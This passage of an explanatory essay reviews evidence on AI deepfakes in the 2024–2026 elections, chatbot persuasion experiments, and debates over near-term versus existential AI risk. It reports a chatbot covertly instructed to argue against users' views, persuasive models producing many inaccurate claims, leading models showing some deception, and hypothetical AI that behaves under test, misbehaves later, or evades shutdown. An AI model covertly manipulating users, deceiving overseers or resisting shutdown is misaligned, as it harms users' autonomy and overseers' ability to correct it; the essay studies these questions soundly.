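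In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told the British parliament that the institute had no conclusive evidence that AI-generated content meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. Stockwell gives two main reasons. AI produced little of the misleading content compared with politicians and influencers who made false claims, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

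Deepfakes did other damage in Britain. Some users made fake pornography of female politicians, which may discourage women from standing for office. Others accused a real candidate of being AI-generated because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse as a result.

### The 2025 elections and the 2026 midterms

In 2025, some American politicians used AI openly in their campaigns. A Republican candidate in Virginia debated an AI version of his Democratic opponent after she refused to debate him, and Andrew Cuomo posted and then deleted a deepfake ad about his opponent in New York, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). The Democrat won the Virginia race. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes attempts in other countries to reduce turnout and to plant false material where chatbots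 would pick it up.

Nobody has a full count of election deepfakes for that year. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* explains that news coverage of them had declined, and databases like WIRED's depend on that coverage, so fewer reported cases wouldn't mean that people were making fewer fakes.

By the midterms of November 2026, AI had become a normal part of American political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had identified 220 AI-generated ones worth over $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the project thought even this was "almost certainly" too low. Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) found that most came from Republican campaigns and put Democrats in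 fictional scenes. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one in which the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, in a video he never filmed, seems to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat.

Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. Javaid (2026) draws the conclusion stated in the article's headline, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The election results are consistent with the ads not swaying voters but can't establish it, because Talarico might have won by more without the ads, and voters had many other reasons to turn against the Republicans.

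Chatbots seem to have played a modest role as a source of election information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In a separate audit, most answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92–95% of the time, but accuracy was lower in Spanish. Many more people see AI answers without asking for them. In a survey reported by Xinhua, about two in five voters had received election details from an AI search summary.

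*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which Ahmed took part. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is real may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

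### Is the supply of falsehoods the limit?

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Their central point is that false stories were already plentiful, and that the influence of these stories is limited by how many people want, notice and trust them. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case.

If AI adds a million false posts to the internet, someone who reads 20 political posts a day, five of them false, will still read 20 a day. The new posts will mostly compete with the five false ones they would have seen anyway. Someone who follows only mainstream news and distrusts everything else may see none of them. Better fakes don't change much either, because a crude video usually convinces people who already want to believe it.

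The midterm ads are consistent with this. The $137 million spent on 220 ads averages about $620,000 per ad, while a convincing fake can cost a dollar to make. Presumably, nearly all the money went toward getting people to see them.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for why deceptive deepfakes are less common than people feared. It found that influencers, consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. These risks would restrain a candidate much more than a foreign intelligence service.

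One good reply to the demand argument is that making falsehoods easier to produce can also help them reach people. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, told Xinhua that propagandists can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past moderators. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets, and some legitimate outlets published them. AI thus helped the operation exploit readers' trust in real publications, a kind of trust that is scarce according to the demand argument.

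Kapoor and Narayanan also say their argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters. Stockwell warns that in local elections, by contrast, voters may be more open-minded about the candidates, while fewer fact-checkers are watching.

Another reply is that deepfakes can make people distrust real evidence. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can claim the recording is fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it is a real danger. It doesn't require anyone to believe a falsehood, so the limited demand for false stories offers little protection against it.

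Researchers have directly measured the benefit of personalising messages and found it small, which weakens another of the critics' worries, that AI will adapt its message to each voter.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can answer objections, which an ad or a fake video can't. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to take a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

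A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about three points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The study also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but trained differently | 3.5 |
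| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The reply-picking method made a small open model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the biggest models, and safeguards at the leading companies can't fully prevent the use of chatbots for propaganda.

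Models persuaded people mainly by giving them many claims to consider, and the most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The average set-up made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. Combining the most effective methods raised the estimated persuasive effect to 15.9 points and the number of claims to 22.5, 30% of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about 0.9 to 6.8.

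When the team told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore don't seem to have made it persuasive, and look more like a side effect of producing so many claims. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that an honest chatbot could be just as persuasive, but a campaign that cares only about winning has little reason to remove the errors.

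### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive newer models and people were. Each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000.

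| Persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an earlier persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It didn't improve their results significantly.

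Speed explains most of AI's lead. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage might well disappear in a spoken debate, where neither side can deliver 300 words almost instantly. Participants were also very poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so frequent errors wouldn't necessarily make a reply less persuasive to them.

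In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when very little money is at stake.

Most of these effects had faded when the team questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team also found no detectable effect on a new donation. A chatbot that reaches voters the night before an election could therefore matter far more than one that reaches them months earlier.

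### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had agreed to talk with someone trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The experiment addressed the fear that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to steer millions of users.

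The team built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, it randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- a control group, which kept the ordinary chatbot
- a covert group, whose chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally
- an overt group, which kept the ordinary chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end

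Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people voting the way the chatbot argued. (Hackenburg's points measure average agreement on a scale, so they aren't directly comparable.)

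Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up, even though the team had chosen it because it relates to everyday questions about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned.

Rarity explains only a small part of the gap between the two effects. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who received it because of their assignment was roughly:

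$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067 \text{ standard deviations}$$

That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is a weaker argument than a full discussion, and the median covert conversation had only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also favored the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards, while someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks before.

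Members of the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but it would lose more users and be easier to catch.

A determined company could make a chatbot more persuasive than the one in this experiment. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be discreet, whereas the earlier British study found that training can make a chatbot much more persuasive. A company could also favour one party across hundreds of subjects. On the other hand, the team paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which many Americans have no firm opinion. Views on abortion or a presidential candidate would probably be harder to change.

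### From paid participants to voters

To estimate the effect of chatbots on an election, we need to know how many voters would have a persuasive conversation and how much of its effect would last until they voted. Suppose a race has a million voters, a campaign gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot, and the conversation changes one in ten of their votes, or 2,000 in total. If 14% of the effect lasts until election day, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found after several months, 280 votes remain. The number would be much larger if the conversations took place on the morning of the election or if half the electorate had them.

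The main obstacle to political persuasion by chatbots at present is probably that few people discuss politics with them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who discuss politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, who are often the hardest to persuade. In a real campaign, the other side would also argue back, perhaps with its own chatbot.

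None of this proves that AI has had no effect on elections. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* notes that there is no agreed way to measure the impact of foreign influence operations. Researchers can't rerun an election without the deepfakes. Comparing voters who saw a fake with voters who didn't is also unreliable, because the two groups probably differed beforehand.

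Even a randomised experiment needs a huge sample to detect a small effect. If voters were evenly split, an experiment would need about 77,000 people in each of two groups to get the margin of error down to half a percentage point. The experiment by Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in its main comparison. The 95% interval around its 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. That rules out anything close to the 21 points of the open conversation, but not a 3-point shift, which would be enough to decide many close elections.

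## Near-term and long-term risk: how the evidence is weighed

People who accept the same findings on jobs, elections and expert opinion can still disagree about what governments should deal with first. Some may put measured harms first because the evidence for them is better. Others may put catastrophe first, even if it is unlikely, because it would be so much worse. Some people reject the choice because they think the two share many causes and remedies.

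Those who put measured harms first often say that the debate neglects people AI is already hurting. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". O'Donovan and colleagues, who found that 3% of researchers named existential risk as their top worry, complain that AI safety research has favoured speculative risks over more immediate ones that fall unequally on different groups. Another argument is practical: a regulator who finds that a hiring program rejects qualified women can order a fix and check whether it worked, but nobody can yet check a plan to prevent an AI takeover in that way.

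The main argument for prioritizing catastrophic risks is that a catastrophe may be irreversible. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its accidents, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. A government that waits for evidence as strong as it would want about harm from hiring software could therefore wait too long.

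*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that near-term and long-term risks are connected because existing AI can make other existential risks worse through its social and political effects. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news source would probably handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

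Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who reviewed the 2024 election deepfakes, think governments should ignore probabilities of AI-caused extinction. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* doesn't object to such forecasts as research. It objects to governments using them to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, when nobody can justify the numbers to a sceptic. The essay considers several possible justifications:

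- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. AI-caused extinction has no comparable set of cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution tell us almost nothing about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI.
- **Theory.** Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. No such model exists for technological progress and politics.
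- **The forecaster's record.** Someone who predicts elections well has not shown that they can predict something as different as extinction.

The rest is personal judgement, which varies enormously from person to person. In the persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. In the sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that the blogger Scott Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three.

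Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better.

That figure depends heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, and only about one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough for the 1% floor to matter. A test that used only rare events would need far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of this would be:

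$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

A few hundred questions could therefore expose someone who regularly says 1% when the truth is one in a million. But the questions would have to be about events other than extinction, so the problem of finding comparable cases, which is the stronger part of the argument, remains.

The essay suggests that the estimates are probably too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. It sets aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because it holds that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle for deciding who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence of whether the true risk is above or below the estimates.

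One reader commented under the essay that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely, since that is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. The objection means that unreliable estimates are not evidence of safety, though it doesn't support any particular estimate.

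### Speculative risks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people to keep control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that more research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because it clearly could happen.

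Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the best-known misalignment story, in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on smaller jobs long before anyone gave it that much power. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would be switched off and redesigned. This argument works well against an AI that misunderstands instructions, but less well against one that behaves during tests and misbehaves later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and think AI can also help detect it.

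The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the distinction between speculative and other risks doesn't hold up. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, and the middle half of forecasts on the website Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 between 16% and 40%. The project concedes that AI is harder to forecast but calls this a difference of degree.

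However, the top of that nuclear range is 2.5 times the bottom, while the top of the AI experts' range for extinction is 48 times the bottom. A government could reasonably plan around the nuclear range and still not know how to plan around the AI range.

The project's better argument is about how to act when estimates are unreliable. In early March 2020, some people thought a Covid-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China. The project says they treated deep uncertainty as if it were evidence of safety. One example chosen in hindsight can't show how often such warnings come true, and the project also mentions the unfounded panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But the asteroid example supports the same argument, because a 2% chance of impact was a good reason to keep watching YR4 even though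 the true risk might have been zero.

Watching an asteroid costs much less than halting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor support some government action and more research into AI risks. The disagreement is about expensive or coercive measures.

There is also now some evidence about the rival worldviews. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiment in which a chatbot raised more for charity than professional canvassers counts against this prediction, although participants were giving away parts of a £1 bonus.

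### Forty million expected deaths

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening by 2050 and would kill 10% of 8 billion people. The 5% is the median forecast of LEAP's experts if AI progress is rapid. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 8\text{ billion} = 40\text{ million}$$

If the chance is a hundred times smaller, at 0.05%, the same calculation gives 400,000 deaths. Over the 24 years to 2050, the two totals average about 1.7 million and 17,000 deaths a year. The larger figure is about two-thirds of the current yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria combined.

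A catastrophe can be very unlikely and still deserve some attention. Dismissing a 0.05% risk only because it is below 1% is a mistake about scale. But the calculation doesn't show how much to spend on the risk, or whether to spend the money on something else.

Doubt about a probability estimate doesn't necessarily make the expected number of deaths small. Someone who thinks 5% and 0.05% are equally likely to be right should use the average, about 2.5%, which gives 20 million deaths. Even someone who gives the higher figure only a 1% chance of being right would expect about 800,000 deaths, twice the 400,000 expected at 0.05%. This is why people who worry about catastrophe aren't reassured when critics call the estimates unreliable.

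Critics distrust calculations of expected deaths because a change in a questionnaire's wording could completely change a policy that depended on them. In the "1-in-X" experiment, the public's median answers implied 400 million expected deaths in one format and about 530 in the other.

The numbers are even harder to use if the loss from extinction includes all the people who might have lived in the future. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. If the loss is large enough, any probability above zero would make preventing extinction everyone's top priority. The calculation above avoids this problem because it counts only people alive today.

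**Tractability.** A large risk is a good use of money only if the money reduces it. The following table shows how many expected deaths a programme would prevent if it cut the risk by a given fraction:

| Reduction in the risk | Deaths prevented if the risk is 5% | Deaths prevented if the risk is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| One part in 100 | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| One part in 1,000 | 40,000 | 400 |
| One part in 100,000 | 400 | 4 |

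If the same money could reliably save 1,000 lives now, the best choice would depend as much on how far the money would reduce the risk from AI as on how large that risk is. Surveys have asked thousands of people about the risk, but the size of the reduction is at least as uncertain. Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that it is unclear how much safety work a forecast already assumes. AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway, so there is no obvious baseline for measuring the effect of doing more.

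An estimate of expected deaths leaves out questions of fairness, such as who is harmed and who decides. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy groups in the global North frame AI risk around a danger to themselves, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It notes that misinformation was already doing damage in Kenya before today's chatbots. Someone could accept the 40 million figure and still think that people harmed today, who gained little from AI, have a stronger claim to help. But a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would almost certainly kill people in poor countries too, and future victims can't lobby for themselves.

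A count of deaths leaves out harms such as a lost career or a stolen election. Comparing these harms with a small chance of mass death requires a judgement about what matters, which better data can inform but not replace.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics, including Tim van Erven in Scientific American, go further and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

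Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, participants saw five news headlines, with opening text, about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

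Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

One result from the second experiment did point towards distraction. The extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The earlier drop was therefore probably a fluke, but it is a reason to keep the question open.

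*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats these experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants saw the headlines only once, in 2024, when extinction had already been in the news for a year, so any distraction could have happened before the experiments began. They also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could give every risk a high score.

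Budgets and legislative time are limited, so a minister might sincerely rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10 and still have only one bill to introduce this year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show how talk of extinction affects funding, regulatory attention or the choice of experts. To test that, researchers would have to estimate what governments and funders would have done without it.

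### The distraction argument in politics

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the political version of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In their reconstruction, four effects of such talk together cause the distraction: it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of today's.

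Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of these. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long been influential in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. The governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

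They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little to prevent an AI takeover. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

Their examples are good evidence that politicians haven't stopped addressing present harms, but weaker evidence that no distraction occurred. A legislature that passed five bills on deepfakes might have passed eight if it had spent less time on extinction risk. Economists face the same counterfactual problem with jobs, and nobody has found a convincing comparison group to test for distraction.

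*We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, October 2026) appeared after the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had set off a political scramble over extinction. Ball objects more to the framing of the debate than to the probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume those who build the technology must know best. This is a fair complaint about whom the media consult, but Coxon accused his employers of gambling with people's lives, so it is hard to see his warning as public relations for them.

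### When present harms become the catastrophe

All these arguments assume that present harms and existential risks are separate. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes this by distinguishing "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is an open takeover, for example by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms that weaken economic and political institutions until society can no longer recover from a shock. On this view, today's misinformation may be an early part of an existential risk rather than a separate problem that draws attention away from it.

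Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work, that need disappears, and no AI system has to rebel for people to lose their influence. The process might go like this:

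1. Firms replace workers with AI because competitors who do so have lower costs.
2. Wages supply less of the government's revenue and AI companies supply more, so the government has less reason to keep citizens employed, educated or content.
3. AI produces most news, entertainment and political argument, and people find it harder to tell what is happening or to organise against it.
4. Officials rely on AI for advice and administration, until nobody can switch it off without bringing public services to a halt.
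5. Citizens can still vote, but they can no longer change the direction of the economy or the state.

Each step could look sensible to the people taking it. Surveys usually list job losses and a polluted information supply separately from loss of control, but in this scenario they would cause it.

The evidence for the later steps is thin. Employment studies so far suggest, at most, reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, which is a long way from making workers unnecessary. Governments could also respond before the process went far, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds while voters still had power. The argument assumes that competition between firms and countries would be strong enough to prevent this. Still, it yields more predictions about the next decade than the argument for a sudden takeover does. Researchers could track the share of national income that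 goes to wages, or how far governments depend on taxes from AI companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, concentrated power and information pollution matter far more than an AI takeover. They partly agree with Kasirzadeh, but think these harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

The near-term and long-term risks that worry experts also overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025–2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%). All five were on a list of possible harms within five years, and at least three could also contribute to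 a catastrophe.

### Shared remedies and conflicting ones

If near-term and long-term risks overlap, some policies should help with both. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" measures, which would be useful however AI develops, whether the risk of extinction is 5% or 0.05%. These include legal protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting, better technical knowledge in government and early warning systems.

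Other policies reduce one danger but worsen another. Allowing anyone to download powerful models spreads power more widely and gives defenders better tools, but nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Restricting such models to a few licensed companies would make them easier to supervise but would concentrate power in those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously favour openness and be ready to change course, but someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would worry that there may not be time for that.

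Even Pinker wrote, years before his latest essay, that the way to deal with a doomsday computer was simple: "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues observe that the open letter calling for a pause applied much the same principle. They add that the principle has to apply before a superintelligence exists, because one that could outwit people would probably get around attempts to switch it off.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027. Two months later, they and three of that scenario's authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Both papers can be right, because people who disagree about the next twenty years may still support the same near-term legislation.

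### How the International AI Safety Report handles uneven evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks by how they arise, not by whether they are near-term or long-term. Its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions and AI's wider effects on society. It therefore groups loss of control with ordinary reliability failures, and effects on jobs with the erosion of human autonomy.

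For each risk, it describes what researchers know and how good the evidence is. It treats scams and fake sexual images made with AI as well-documented harms, but says there is little systematic data on how common they are. It finds no overall effect on employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. It says that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagree about how likely this danger is.

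The report calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may occur first. Recognizing this dilemma doesn't settle which risk a minister should put first, and the report gives no overall probability of catastrophe that would settle it. A minister can still see that a well-documented risk isn't necessarily large and that disagreement among experts doesn't show a risk is safe to ignore.

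The report's assessments also go out of date at different speeds. When a better model appears, a finding that AI can't yet do something may no longer be true, but fraudsters' use of cloned voices remains established. The report came out in February 2026, so its statement that current systems couldn't escape human control is about older models than today's.
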